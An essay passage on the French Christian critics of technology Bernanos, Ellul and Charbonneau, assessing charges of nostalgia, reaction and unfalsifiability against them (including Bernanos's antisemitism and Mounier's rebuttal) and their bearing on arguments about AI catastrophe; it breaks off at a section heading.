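# Charges of nostalgia and reaction against French Christian critics of technology, and their bearing on fears of AI catastrophe

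## Three critics of technological society and the three charges against them

Technocritique is the French word for criticism of modern technology as a social order, rather than of particular machines. Much of its vocabulary comes from three French writers: the Catholic novelist Georges Bernanos (1888–1948), the Protestant historian and theologian Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), and Ellul's friend Bernard Charbonneau (1910–1996), who taught history and geography at a teachers' college near Pau. Their critics consider all three nostalgic. They point to Bernanos's monarchism, to a fatalism in Ellul that no evidence seems able to change, and to Charbonneau's attachment to the countryside.

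Some of these writers' intellectual heirs in France now draw on their books to reject the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. If the books are merely nostalgic, that may be a reason to discount the argument about AI too, depending on what exactly the writers' accusers have shown. The accusers' charges differ more than the word "nostalgia" suggests.

### The three writers

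Bernanos made his name in 1926 with *Sous le soleil de Satan*, a novel about a country priest. According to *Dood van Bernanos*, a Dutch essay on his death, the philosopher Jacques Maritain discovered him. As a young man he had been a militant of Action française, the royalist and nationalist movement led by Charles Maurras, and he remained a monarchist after he left it. Later he wrote mostly polemics, among them *La France contre les robots* ("France against the robots", 1947). In the passage that Avarvarei and Dominte (2019) quote, Bernanos says the danger lies in the growing number of people who learn from childhood to want only what machines can give, not in the multiplication of machines, as the title might suggest. This idea can be called the robotisation of humans, meaning that the chief danger of machines is that people come to think and live like them.

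Ellul taught the history of law. The Vichy government dismissed him from his chair at Strasbourg after he warned his Alsatian students against it, and he spent the rest of the war farming near Bordeaux, working with the Resistance and hiding Jewish families. He is recognized as one of the Righteous Among the Nations. His main books on technology are *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), which was published in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*, *Le Système technicien* (1977) and *Le Bluff technologique* (1988). He also wrote a good deal of theology. His central claim is that technique is autonomous. By technique he means roughly all the methods that people choose for their efficiency, and he argues that it now develops by its own logic and is no longer governed by politics, economics or morality. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, recounts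 that he sent an essay to a conference whose editor wanted to put technology under "the control of reason", and that the essay doubted such control was still possible.

Charbonneau is the least known of the three and, by Ellul's account, the source of much that made Ellul famous. In a passage Bernard-Maugiron quotes in *Bernard Charbonneau & Jacques Ellul*, Ellul says he would have discovered nothing without Charbonneau. Roy, in *Ecological Personalism*, calls Charbonneau the "intellectual mentor" of the pair and reports that he saw the role of technique first, asked Ellul to develop it, and kept the state as his own subject. Charbonneau found no publisher for the resulting book, *L'État*, and issued it himself in 1949. He later wrote *Le Jardin de Babylone* (1969), on nature, and *Le Système et le chaos* (1973), on endless growth.

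Charbonneau's central claim is that the human species is undergoing a *Grande Mue*, or great moulting. Daniel Cérézuelle, whose introduction to Charbonneau accompanies Roy's paper, explains it as a change that began with the industrial mobilisation of the First World War and has reinforced itself ever since. Nobody chose most of its effects, and nobody controls it. Growing technical power disorganises nature and society, and the disorder requires more experts and more administration, which reduces people's freedom. Charbonneau's wartime record differs from Ellul's. He opposed fascism in print, but by his own account he had vowed in July 1939 to devote himself to the question of progress and stay out of the war, and he later refused an invitation to join a Resistance network.

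The label "Christian" fits some of these men better than others. Bernanos was a Catholic whose criticism of his age is thoroughly religious. He wrote that nobody understands modern civilisation without seeing in it "a universal conspiracy against every kind of inner life", and an admiring French essay, *Georges Bernanos*, takes him to mean a world closed to God's grace. Ellul converted in his teens to Protestantism, his mother's religion, and after the war put much of his hope for social change in the Reformed Church.

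Charbonneau had a Protestant father and a Catholic mother and spent six years in the Protestant scouts, but he became an agnostic who described himself as "post-Christian." Ellul remembered him as rather violently anti-Christian, a man who attacked Christians every time the two met. Yet Frédéric Rognon reports in the Ellul Forum (2020) that Charbonneau recited the Our Father every day to the end of his life, and that he credited Christianity with inventing freedom while blaming it for unleashing the power that devastates nature. In the same issue, the political scientist Patrick Chastenet counts 25 articles by Charbonneau, totaling over 350 pages, in the Protestant review *Foi & Vie* between 1951 and 1994. An objection to Christian belief therefore hardly affects Charbonneau's case. It affects only part of Ellul's, since he tried to keep his sociology and his theology in separate books, but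 it challenges the central argument of Bernanos's.

### Personalism and the meaning of "technique"

Ellul and Charbonneau developed their shared ideas within personalism, a French movement of the 1930s that put the free, responsible person above both the market and the state. Its best-known journal was *Esprit*, which the Catholic philosopher Emmanuel Mounier launched in 1932. Ellul and Charbonneau ran an affiliated group in Bordeaux, held discussion camps in the Pyrenees, and in 1935 wrote the "Directives pour un manifeste personnaliste". Roy describes it in *Books by Bernard Charbonneau* as the only known text they openly wrote together. In it they argue that a bourgeois ideal of security and comfort oppresses people more than financial powers do, and they call for an ascetic society that would guarantee everyone a minimum and refuse the pursuit of more. They left *Esprit* around 1937.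 According to Rollison's *Ellul and Personalism*, Ellul's reasons included Mounier's preference for publishing over action and a Catholic optimism about human nature that Ellul, as a Protestant, could not share.

The "Directives" already contain the idea of technique that Ellul made famous nineteen years later. They argue that economic and political power becomes concentrated by means of technique, which they describe as a general process with intellectual, economic, political, legal and mechanical forms, rather than an industrial one. In the English edition of his book, Ellul defined technique as all the methods, in every area of life, that people have reached by reasoning and that have "absolute efficiency". The P2P Foundation quotes his warning, from the same note, that the word "does not mean machines". His definition applies "for a given stage of development", so the most efficient method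 is the best that people know at the time, and the search for it never ends.

Technique, in Ellul's sense, does not require a machine. In *The Technological Society*, he gives the example of chewing. Most people eat the way their families taught them to, but someone who chews by a method that nutritional scientists have devised is practising a technique. Ellul uses the example against the economist Jean Fourastié, who had defined technical progress as a rise in output from a fixed quantity of labour or raw material. Chewing this way has a yield of a kind, Ellul replies, but the yield has little to do with economics. Surgery and propaganda are techniques as well. In each case, as AU Press puts it in a guide to his sociology, calculation has moved into an area that people used to leave to instinct, tradition, values or chance.

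Under this definition, both a chatbot and the performance reviews of the engineers who built it are technique. This breadth lets the theory apply to many things, but it also contributes to one of the charges.

### What each charge would have to show

The three charges often appear together. In *Of roots and fruit*, a mostly friendly review of Chastenet's book on the anarchist roots of ecology, Vaillant (2024) raises several objections to Ellul and Charbonneau within one paragraph. He wonders whether the "neither right nor left" politics of the 1930s prepared the ground for fascism, as the historian Zeev Sternhell has argued. He doubts that Charbonneau's "feeling of nature" makes a safe rallying cry. He also asks whether words like Technology, with a capital letter, name a cause deeper than capitalism or are only a slide into "abstract idealism". Each of these objections needs a different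 kind of evidence.

A reactionary wants to restore a past social or political order, such as a monarchy or the old authority of the Church, so the charge concerns a writer's political aims. To prove it, a critic has to show what the writer wanted in place of the present, by pointing to a programme, an allegiance or a regime he defended. Hostility to factories or motorways does not prove it, because an anarchist may share that hostility. The evidence is clearly strongest against Bernanos. A writer's own denials are some evidence, but they do not settle the matter. Charbonneau, for example, rejected both the reactionary's clinging to the past and the progressive's adaptation to the present as surrenders. Sternhell raises the further question of whether a writer's ideas helped reactionaries, which they can do even if he was not one. Answering it would require studying who read him and what they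 did with his ideas.

A romantic judges the present against an idealised picture of the past or of nature. To prove that a writer is romantic, a critic must show that the picture is false and that the writer's verdict depends on the false part. Charbonneau's memory of Bordeaux before the war, which Bernard-Maugiron reprints, is a good test case. He recalls that cats and dogs lived in the street in front of the main post office, that people set the pace and machines followed it, and that the first unfenced meadow was half an hour's walk away. The passage is lovely enough to invite suspicion, but Charbonneau also calls the old quarter squalid, and the distance to the meadow could be checked on a map. A critic would have a stronger case against what he leaves out. Bernard-Maugiron's own account of the city mentions an underclass crammed into the Mériadeck district, who may not have thought slow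 traffic the most important thing about the place. But if Charbonneau claims only that cars took over streets that people had used for talking, the slums do not refute him.

A claim is unfalsifiable if it is framed so that no possible observation would count against it, whoever makes it and whatever that person longs for. To support this charge, a critic has to go through the conceivable outcomes and show that the theory's defenders would treat every one as support or as irrelevant. A good place to start is *Technique and Control*, the AU Press guide to Ellul already cited. It argues that environmental movements respond to the damage technology does with regulation, planning and education, which are themselves techniques, so the movements become "carriers" of what they oppose. On this argument, technique wins whether the movements fail or succeed by passing laws. The same guide also holds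 that the test of such a theory is how accurately it reflects social reality, and that seventy years of later history allow readers to judge. That is the right sort of reply, but it would be better if it named an event from those seventy years that could have counted against Ellul.

Critics often charge Ellul with both unfalsifiability and fatalism, the view that human decisions cannot change the course of technology. These are separate charges. A critic who says that events have refuted Ellul's fatalism is treating it as testable, and cannot also complain that nothing could refute it unless the two complaints are about different sentences of Ellul's. They may well be, but it takes some work to tell which sentences each complaint is about.

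### From the author to the claim

If a critic proves one of the charges, the consequences for the writer's arguments depend on which charge it is. Rejecting a claim because of who made it or where it came from, rather than because of its content, is the genetic fallacy. If a man who sells ferry tickets says a bridge is unsafe, his trade is a good reason to have an engineer inspect it, but it doesn't show that the bridge is safe. Similarly, proof that Bernanos wanted a king would not show that people raised among machines keep desires of their own. Admirers can commit the same fallacy. Ellul's courage in the war is not evidence for the autonomy of technique, just as Charbonneau's abstention is not evidence against the *Grande Mue*.

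The other two charges are less prone to this fallacy. If a comparison with the past rests on a false picture, only the conclusions that depend on the comparison fail. A claim that no observation could count against is defective whatever the politics of the person making it. So the charge of reaction may do the least damage to a writer's arguments, though it does the most to his reputation.

This matters for AI because the tradition's heirs reject concern about AI catastrophe, the view that advanced AI could escape human control or otherwise cause death or loss of power on a vast scale. One can hold this view without believing that catastrophe is likely. The claim that humans are being robotised is about what people become when the machines work as intended. The two claims are compatible, so using robotisation to dismiss concern about catastrophe requires a further premise, for instance that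 talk of catastrophe distracts people from what is already happening to them.

The three writers might not have supplied that premise. As AU Press presents him, Ellul left general nuclear war out of his forecast because he thought a social theorist could not foresee it, which is not the same as saying that it would not happen. Charbonneau went further and in 1945, within months of Hiroshima, wrote "An deux mille" ("The Year 2000"), an essay on the implications of the atomic bomb that Roy places among the founding texts of political ecology.

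## Bernanos: monarchism, antisemitism and the old France

Bernanos gives his accusers more to work with than Ellul or Charbonneau do, and some of it is a good deal worse than nostalgia.

### From the Camelots du roi to Drumont

As a young man Bernanos joined the Camelots du roi, who sold Action française's newspaper and fought its opponents in the streets. According to *La forme littéraire de l'engagement chez Georges Bernanos* (Loiseau, 2017), he also worked for the movement's regional paper in Normandy, and his enthusiasm lasted until at least 1920. This youthful allegiance would prove little about a book he wrote in his fifties, but he was past forty when he gave talks and published articles about Édouard Drumont in 1929 and 1930, largely for an Action française audience. He made them into *La Grande Peur des bien-pensants* ("The great fear of the right-thinking", 1931), whose subtitle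 is Drumont's name.

Drumont wrote *La France juive* (1886), an enormous bestseller that blamed the Jews for the ills of modern France, and in 1892 he founded a daily, *La Libre Parole*, to continue the campaign. By 1931, as Bernanos himself remarked, the public had forgotten Drumont, so Bernanos chose to revive him without any pressure to do so. Loiseau summarises Bernanos (1947), *La Grande peur des bien-pensants*, as an admiring biography, and she heads one section of her thesis with a quotation that calls antisemitism "a great political idea". The librarians who catalogued the book for the French defence ministry judge it more kindly, writing that Bernanos set out to explain Drumont's theses in their historical setting, not to justify them. He may have done some explaining, but he could still have admired Drumont.

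Bernanos could not have known in 1931 what some of Drumont's followers would go on to do. Jean Drault, once a leading figure at *La Libre Parole*, ran a pro-German daily after the defeat of 1940 and then *Au Pilori*, a weekly that practised blackmail. He went on trial in Paris in November 1946. Kauffmann, who has also written a biography of Drumont, presents Drault as a link between the Dreyfus Affair and the antisemitism of the Occupation.

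In its strongest form, the charge is that Bernanos's later book about machines, *La France contre les robots*, retells Drumont's story with a new villain. Drumont had helped to expose the bribery around the Panama Canal company, and he identified corrupt money with Jews. In Bernanos's book the enemy is speculation, which he associates with the English-speaking world, and he holds French civilisation incompatible with an "Anglo-Saxon" idolatry of technology. He sets the same Christian and royal France against both enemies, and its heroes in *Les Grands Cimetières sous la lune* (Bernanos 1938) are Saint Louis and Joan of Arc. He never stopped being a monarchist. If the charge is right, his hostility to machines is only the hostility to the modern world that he learned from Maurras, and a reader who rejects Maurras has no reason to accept it. The philosopher Luc Ferry has since widened this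 kind of complaint into a general charge of antimodernism.

### Majorca, Brazil and the word "antisemite"

The political part of the charge can be partly answered. Bernanos broke publicly with Maurras in 1932. *La Grande Peur* was already partly a move against him, because some royalists used Drumont's memory to dispute Maurras's claim to be Drumont's heir. Competing for an antisemite's legacy does Bernanos little credit, but it shows that he was no longer a loyal follower of Maurras when he wrote the book that most damages his reputation.

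Bernanos was living on Majorca when the generals rose against the Republic in July 1936, starting the Spanish Civil War. At first he sympathised with them, and one of his sons joined the Falange, the Spanish fascist party. Then he watched Franco's side round up and shoot suspected opponents on the island while the clergy looked on or approved. *Les Grands Cimetières sous la lune* ("The great cemeteries under the moon") grew out of eight articles that he wrote between May 1936 and January 1937, some of them for the Catholic weekly *Sept*. The book, published during the war, is a Catholic royalist's attack on a regime that most of the French Catholic right supported. Calling a writer reactionary is a claim about what he wants in place of the present, so Bernanos's rejection of the most promising Catholic counter-revolution of his lifetime is strong evidence against the charge.

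Many readers go further and take the book for a conversion, like André Gide's after his journey to the Soviet Union. Loiseau doubts this with good reason, since Bernanos stressed the kinship between his two polemics and placed both under Drumont's patronage. In each he attacks the *bien-pensants*, the respectable Catholics who make their peace with money and power. By 1938, however, he had also brought machines into his polemic. *Great Cemeteries under the Moon*, an English-language article about the book, quotes a passage in which a gigantic machine devours "imbeciles" by the thousand and spreads them around the globe. The theme thus appears in his book against Franco nine years before the Paris edition of *La France contre les robots*.

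Bernanos left for South America in 1938 and spent the war in Brazil, writing against Vichy. The film critic Nicole Brenez, in a note that the magazine Sabzian republished in 2023, dates *La France contre les robots* to 5 January 1945 and says the Free French committee in Brazil held the copyright of the first edition. Later that month a court in Lyon sentenced Maurras to life imprisonment for helping the enemy. According to Brenez, Bernanos calls on France to give the world another revolution, in line with those of 1789 and the Paris Commune, the workers' rising of 1871. He writes in the book that in 1789 all the French briefly shared in a tradition of liberty, "with a simple, unanimous faith".

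That sentence does not quite make Bernanos a republican. The king was still on his throne in 1789, and a royalist can admire the year of the Estates General while detesting 1793. But the sentence does show that Bernanos did not want to restore the old regime as it was. The Commune is harder to reconcile with royalism, although there is a link here too, because Loiseau places Bernanos's contempt for the bourgeoisie in the same line as that of late nineteenth-century writers with anarchist sympathies. Bernanos was not a fascist, and the histories of French fascism that Zeev Sternhell, Philippe Burrin and Robert Soucy published in the 1980s do not mention him.

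His record on the Jews is harder to defend. During the war he condemned their persecution, and in an article of May 1944 he wrote that the word "antisemite" horrified him more and more because Hitler had dishonoured it for ever. Readers still disagree about what he meant. He may have meant that, as a former admirer of Drumont, he could no longer bear even the word for what he had admired. He may also have regretted that Hitler had damaged the reputation of something he still thought respectable. The rest of the article does not settle the matter in his favour, since he still maintains that there is a "Jewish question".

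Loiseau describes two ways of reading Bernanos's 1931 book. Severe readers see an antisemitic pamphlet that proves what Action française and Catholic prejudice had done to him. Indulgent readers see a curiosity or a lapse, with some value as a picture of France before 1914. The severe reading seems better for 1931. For the war years, it is fairer to say that he came to hate what antisemites were doing and opposed it when some of his old comrades were taking part, but he does not seem to have taken back what he had written about Drumont.

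### The argument of *La France contre les robots*

Serge Albouy, who wrote a book on Bernanos's politics, complained that Bernanos's formulations are sometimes more striking than solid and that he breaks off discussion to insult his opponents. *La France contre les robots* fits this description, since large parts of it berate "imbeciles", but it also contains an argument.

Bernanos starts from profit. He denies that free enterprise leads by itself to happiness, because there will always be "more to gain by satisfying man's vices than his needs". His reasoning seems to be that needs such as hunger can be satisfied, but the appetite for speed, flattery or distraction has no natural limit, so a manufacturer who pursues profit will end up serving that appetite.

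Speed is Bernanos's main example. He imagines the modern traveller's delight at having his coffee in Paris, his aperitif in Chandernagore, in India, and his dinner in San Francisco. He asks where all these people are going and answers that they are running away from themselves. He expects the progress that thrills them to let tanks in the next war throw flame two thousand metres instead of fifty. After that war, he expects them to go back to congratulating themselves on getting from Paris to Marseille in a quarter of an hour.

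The state gains from the same habits of mind. In a passage that English readers know from *France Against the Robots*, an ordinary Frenchman of an earlier day objects to a new method of identification devised by Alphonse Bertillon, who ran the Paris police's identification service. People tell him that he has nothing to lose, since "only the criminal benefits from hiding". He sees the force of this but remains unconvinced. Bernanos explains that the procedure still threatens only criminals, but the word "criminal" has grown to cover anyone whom the regime, the party or its leader dislikes. The man could not have foreseen this. So the danger of a means of identification depends less on the laws in force when it is introduced than on those that later governments may pass.

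Bernanos still rejects breaking the machines as an absurd dream, and compares it to the mistake of the iconoclasts, who smashed images and thought they had destroyed beliefs. He fears the robotisation of humans, but he doesn't claim that robotised people lose their souls. He writes that a man can keep his soul without feeling it or being at all inconvenienced by it, and that in the civilisation of machines the inner life gradually comes to look abnormal. No ideology directs this process, which follows from what he regards as the one principle of that civilisation, the primacy of action.

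Bernanos concludes that progress is now in technique and no longer in man, and that "a world won for Technique is lost for Liberty." Brenez summarises him as saying that machines rule under every regime, whether Nazi, capitalist, democratic or communist. According to *Bernanos over de teleurgang der Westerse cultuur*, a Dutch-language review from just after the war, he attributes the war to human docility, to minds that no longer want to think for themselves, rather than to Hitler or fascism. The reviewer adds that a third world war already threatens even though Hitler is dead. Bernanos places what hope he has in the young, whose generous impulses he expects to revolt against such a material society.

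### Mounier's objection

Emmanuel Mounier, the founder of *Esprit*, answered Bernanos almost at once. In June 1947 he spoke on "the machine in the dock" at a conference of sociologists in Paris. *La petite peur du XXe siècle* ("The little fear of the twentieth century"; Mounier, 1959) collects this talk with two others from 1946 to 1948. Mounier died in 1950, and the 1959 date is that of a later edition.

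Mounier begins by distinguishing the fear of machines from machine-breaking. Workers who smashed looms were defending their jobs and pay, and the labour movement soon learned to blame the owners' use of the machine instead of the machine itself. Mounier says the "myth" of the evil machine comes from middle-class people whose schooling kept them from working with tools. He accuses them of writing pamphlets against the railway and then taking the train. Bernanos, he says, reproaches himself for not having attacked the machines fifty years earlier, but does no more than write eloquently against them.

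Mounier's main complaint is that Bernanos blames machines for the faults of capitalism. Bernanos wanted to disgust people with machines, "that is to say" with a life devoted to output, efficiency and finally profit. Mounier italicizes "that is to say" because he thinks the words after it describe capitalism. Machines took their shape from the capitalist society in which they developed, he argues, and could take a different one in another society. He adds that humanity has had machines for only two centuries and is still reacting like a man who hears a car horn close behind him, jumps and makes a few foolish movements before stepping sensibly aside. He answers Bernanos's claim that technology grows less like a living being than like a cancer by pointing out that the cells of an embryo also divide fast.

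Mounier also makes a theological objection, which may be the most serious one for a Catholic. He thinks that Christians who despise technology in the name of the spirit have inherited the ancient world's contempt for manual work. God tells Adam to subdue the earth and puts him in the garden to work it before the Fall, so work cannot be merely a punishment, and Christ was a carpenter. Mounier maintains that the Christians who expected the end of the world around the year 1000 built churches and organised truces, while his own contemporaries talk about the Apocalypse to avoid seeing their part in Europe's disorder. He calls the proper Christian attitude a "tragic optimism". He traces the gloomier kind of Christianity in part to Maurras, who taught a generation that the Renaissance, the Reformation and the Revolution were three steps of one decline. Bernanos, he writes, joins this current in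 his own "prophetic, cavalier and tumultuous" way.

Simone de Beauvoir later used Mounier's phrase "the little fear of the twentieth century" for a more directly political purpose. *El pensamiento político de la derecha*, the Spanish version of her essay on right-wing thought, presents this fear as the latest form of an old conservative panic. In it she quotes the novelist Jules Romains's remark that to be on the right is to fear for what exists. That description fits Bernanos poorly, since he would have been glad to see most of what existed in 1947 disappear.

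Horák (1992), in *Emmanuel Mounier a Georges Bernanos*, presents the two men as the case for and the case against technical modernism. The contrast fits their tone, but they are much closer in substance. Near the end of his lecture, Mounier concedes that the machine puts distance between a decision and its victims, that it gets people used to ready-made forms of feeling and thought, and that some of the most direct threats to the person arise "from the very heart" of the technical world. He quotes with approval Bernanos's line about a universal conspiracy against inner life. He also says that Marx had no grounds for blaming alienation on capitalism alone, since the same troubles appear under very different regimes and technique seems to carry an excess of its own. This answers much of the complaint that Bernanos blamed the machine when he should have blamed capitalism, because if the trouble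 follows the machine from one regime to another, he was right not to blame profit alone.

Mounier also takes physical danger seriously. Humanity has acquired the power to kill itself, he writes, and he would like to intern, in great comfort, the reasonable people who promise that wisdom will prevail. He has less patience with the idea of machines that escape their makers. He retells at some length Samuel Butler's fantasy, in the novel *Erewhon*, of machines that evolve until humans are only their parasites, then drops it with the words "let us leave the myth".

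The remaining disagreement between the two men is about the future of machinery. Mounier expects its growth to level off, partly because people's appetite for comforts will soon be satisfied. He cites the telephone as an invention that could no longer be improved. This was a reasonable guess in 1947, but it turned out to be very wrong. Bernanos had the better theory of demand, because he thought that selling to unlimited appetites would always pay more than selling to needs. But Mounier has the better argument about how machines affect taste. A young peasant who turns a knob on a winter evening and hears a singer from Harlem has more to want than his grandfather had. Mounier says the Kodak trains the eyes of thousands of young people, and radio, if managed sensibly, can train the ear of a public far larger than any concert audience. People who want only what machines can give them may therefore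 want many things, some of them excellent.

Mounier's case is weakest where he explains hostility to machines psychologically, as the reaction of a bewildered child or of an adolescent afraid to leave his mother. Some of Bernanos's readers may well feel that way, but their fear could still be justified, and explaining it does not answer the passage about the police.

### Which claims need the old France

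The claim about profit in *La France contre les robots* is among the easiest to separate from Bernanos's monarchism. It requires a view of how markets work and a moral distinction between needs and vices. A liberal economist will want to know who draws that distinction, but the distinction does not depend on having a monarchy. The claim does not depend on Drumont's antisemitism either, because it concerns a temptation that any seller faces, whereas Drumont's theory required a particular people to blame. It is fair to ask whether Bernanos's habits of mind led him merely to put the speculator in the Jew's place, but the answer does not affect his reasoning about profit.

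The passage on identification does look back to a better past, but that past is the Third Republic, not the old France. Bertillon worked for the Republic, and the freedom Bernanos misses is that of a citizen under a government royalists despised. Bernanos somewhat idealizes this period. A law of 1912 required itinerant people, in practice mostly Gypsies, to carry booklets with their measurements and fingerprints, whether or not they had committed a crime. He overlooked this law, which strengthens his argument because it shows that a procedure meant for criminals was already spreading to people the state merely distrusted.

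His claim about people who want only what machines can give is harder to defend, because it requires that more people once wanted something else. Bernanos tends to place those people in Christian France, where he cannot count them. But a sceptic could instead compare one generation with the next in the same town, and ask how many sing, pray, go for walks without a purpose or can sit alone in a room. The claim could turn out false, and Mounier's peasant is a reason to suspect that it is at least exaggerated, but its truth does not depend on anything about the monarchy.

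Bernanos's concern for the inner life rests on Christianity. He thinks it a disaster for a man to have a soul and not notice, because the soul is where God reaches him. A secular reader can translate this into a worry about attention or solitude and keep something valuable, but will lose the gravity. Still, the Christian premise does not support the charge of reaction. Mounier, who was no royalist, accepted Bernanos's sentence about inner life while rejecting the gloom that went with it.

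In *Why We Live in a World of Machines*, a late essay in translation, Bernanos worries about machines that can destroy, but he is more disturbed that people will come to understand themselves on the model of the machine. Elsewhere he describes the atomic bomb as a hand so fine that it shells atoms like peas, and says that the aim is no longer to dominate matter but to destroy it. That last remark is the epigraph to Word on Fire's *Georges Bernanos and Pope Leo XIV Against the Robots* (2025), an American Catholic essay. He thus saw physical destruction as the lesser danger but still a real one, and neither danger depends on who governs France.

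Bernanos's royalism may have influenced his claim that machines rule equally under every regime. Action française taught its members to see parliamentary democracy as a fraud, and a man with that training would find it easy to lump democracies and dictatorships together. The claim also has independent support, since Mounier reached a milder version of it from the left. But "docility" does not explain why Germany invaded Poland, or why some docile populations had concentration camps and others did not. Bernanos acted better than his theory, spending five years writing in support of one side in a war between regimes that he considered equally ruled by machines.

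Bernanos's argument fails where it does depend on the old France. His contrast between French liberty and Anglo-Saxon technique is bad history, as Mounier's examples show. The French monarchy had armament works under Colbert, and in 1785, four years before the Revolution, French gunsmiths were already making muskets from standardised parts. Bertillon was French as well. Medeiros, in *The expulsion to iron of a non-viable fetus*, a Brazilian doctoral thesis, describes the larger story that Bernanos builds around the contrast, in which the modern world takes shape as the values of Christendom lose their worth, while a centralised state and a growing number of machines take away people's liberties one after another. The first half of this story assumes that Christendom was better than what followed. The second half conflicts with Tocqueville's finding that the kings began the centralising and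 the Revolution only finished it. A reader who wants the state to have less hold on citizens therefore has no obvious reason to look to the monarchy.

His remedy depends even more heavily on the old France. Bernanos expects rescue to come from honour and from a France with a special duty to the rest of the world, and his models of both are Saint Louis and Joan of Arc. Without them, he is left with the hope that the young will rebel, which is common among people who despair of their own generation.

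This leaves a set of particular warnings, about profit, police files, speed and habit, and the formula that a world won for technique is lost for liberty. The warnings can be checked one at a time, and some have held up well. The formula is harder to check, because Bernanos gives no way to tell how much liberty is lost to a given amount of technique, or what a country that had kept both would look like. Ellul's critics raise the same problem with his work, though he is a far more systematic writer.

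## Ellul: fatalism and claims that cannot be tested

Bernanos never explained, step by step, why a world won for technique should be lost for liberty, but Ellul does. He begins the last chapter of *The Technological Society* by saying of the new technical world that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". He makes most of his argument for this in the second chapter, where he discusses at length six characteristics of modern technique. Some critics say the argument makes him a fatalist, and others say he has framed it so that no evidence could count against it.

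### The six characteristics

Ellul calls the first characteristic automatism. He thinks that people no longer really choose between methods. Once someone has measured the results, the more efficient method is simply the right one, just as 4 is larger than 3 whatever anyone feels about it. Ellul mentions a union leader who called productivity "a social scourge" in a recession and drew strong protest, because he had put a personal judgment before the rule that people must produce whatever they can. Technical methods also displace traditional ones. In Ellul's view, Lenin developed a political technique that let even mediocre politicians get decent results with few resources, so his opponents had to develop their own technique or use far more resources. Ellul concludes that anyone who keeps to older methods for the sake of freedom will lose to rivals who do not.

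Ellul uses "self-augmentation" to mean that technical progress now comes mostly from earlier technical progress. Thousands of trained people add small improvements, and it matters little who adds the next one. He points out that atomic researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had all reached almost the same point by 1939. Solving one problem also tends to create another. His example is the kitchen unit that grinds food waste and sends it down the drain. The waste pollutes the rivers, so engineers have to find a way to put oxygen back into the water. Ellul states two laws, that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation and that it grows geometrically, because each new method can combine with all the others. He limits the first law to techniques taken together, since any single technique may run into a barrier.

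Monism is the claim that all techniques form one whole, so that nobody can keep the good parts and throw away the bad. Ellul's main example is the police. In 1951 the Paris prefect of police described "suspect files" on everyone the police had ever suspected of anything, even where no legal proceedings had followed. Ellul guesses that such files would cover half the adult men in the country. He argues that a force that wants to be sure of catching criminals has to watch everybody, so he regards the surveillance of innocent people as part of good police work and not as an abuse of it. Bernanos feared what later governments would do with police files, but Ellul's argument does not depend on a bad government.

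Ellul next argues that techniques are necessarily linked, using the history of textiles as his example. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, so they needed more yarn. The spinning jenny then produced more yarn than they could use, which led Cartwright to invent the power loom. Factories needed planning, credit and transport. Their workers crowded into cities, which needed town planning and, when life there became intolerable, mass amusements. Eventually somebody had to coordinate all this, so the state developed techniques of its own, along with the propaganda that makes people put up with the result. Ellul concludes that nobody can remove one part of this structure without changing the whole.

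Technique is also universal, in that it spreads to every country and every activity. Ellul describes the building of an oil port at Lavera, on the French Mediterranean coast. Tankers of more than 30,000 tons needed a certain depth of water, special docks and reservoirs. In ports without them, companies had to unload into smaller vessels, which added about three dollars to the cost of each ton. Any country that wants oil at the world price must therefore build the same kind of port, whatever its religion or constitution.

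The last characteristic is autonomy. The American engineer Frederick Taylor treated the factory as a closed organism and thought its designer need not consider what it made or why. Ellul thinks this now holds for technique as a whole, except that technique must still respect the laws of nature. Mechanised bakeries failed at first, he says, because living matter limited what machines could do, and manufacturers succeeded only after changing the bread and then the public's taste. He makes no such exception for governments. If a state intervenes for moral or sentimental reasons, he says, it will have a negative effect or none. If it uses political technique, the result is only "the combined effect of two techniques". He says there is no other possibility.

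Together, these characteristics seem to leave nobody able to control technique. A minister who dislikes one effect of a new technique, for example, could not keep the benefits and drop the harm, because according to monism they come together. She could ban the technique, but other techniques now depend on it, and rival countries will go on using it. If she waits for progress to slow down, each new problem will prompt another invention. If she appeals to the public, they will pick whichever method gives the better yield. Even if she regulates the technique well, with good experts and effective enforcement, she will be extending another technique, that of government.

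Ellul's case for automatism is much stronger than his case for monism. Automatism depends on competition, which does punish people who decline to use an effective method. Monism depends partly on bad examples. Ellul claims that researchers had to develop the atomic bomb before they could develop atomic power, because the peaceful use requires solving all the problems of the bomb and several more. But a power station does not need the mechanism that makes a bomb explode, and Canada developed its own power reactors without building a bomb.

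### The charge of fatalism

Fatalism is probably the most common complaint about Ellul. Samuel Matlack surveys the book's reception in The New Atlantis. He cites the historian Christopher Lasch, who objected in 1970 to its "technological determinism", and a reviewer who a year later found something absurd in Ellul's tireless insistence that there was no hope of escape. EBSCO, which publishes reference summaries for libraries, says that for Ellul people are powerless before technique and can only go ahead. This is a fair summary of the second chapter, where Ellul writes that "no power on earth can withstand its pressures".

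The complaint came up again with Ellul's *The Technological Bluff*, the English version of *Le Bluff technologique*. A reviewer for the Acton Institute, an American think tank that defends free markets on religious grounds, agrees with Ellul that television and computers can isolate people, but accuses him of a determinism that neglects free will. The reviewer considers this a theological failing in a Christian, since God took the risk of making people free. But the passage quoted as evidence fits the accusation poorly. In it, Ellul says that people who have both techniques and freedom will use that freedom to produce things that are "absurd, empty, and useless". This is a low and perhaps unfair opinion of what people do with freedom, but a determinist would say that they have no freedom to misuse. Geoffrey Bromiley, who translated the book, doubted that it could stop the march of events,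 but he thought that Ellul had some hope, perhaps more of the New World than of the Old.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg makes a subtler objection, to what he calls essentialism. This is the belief that technology has one fixed nature, usually the drive for efficiency, which causes the main troubles of modern life. His main target is Martin Heidegger, with whom the French philosopher Dominique Bourg also associates Ellul. If technology has a fixed nature, people can only accept or refuse it as a whole, and Ellul does speak of a choice of "all or nothing". Feenberg replies that designers and users decide what a device is for and can decide differently. One of his cases is the Minitel, a terminal that the French telephone service gave to households in the 1980s for looking up information. Many users preferred to exchange messages with strangers, and this became one of the network's main uses.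 The technology critic Evgeny Morozov similarly asks people to stop talking about Technology "with a big T" and to study particular technologies.

Ellul has a partial answer. He never claimed that technique makes everything alike, and he says that the best method will vary with climate, country and population. But he also maintains that each technique has only one proper use, set by its own rules. He says that a driver who kills his neighbours with a car is committing a crime, not using the car. The Minitel is a good counterexample, because its users found a second use that worked well and that the telephone service had not planned.

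### Why no evidence seems to count against him

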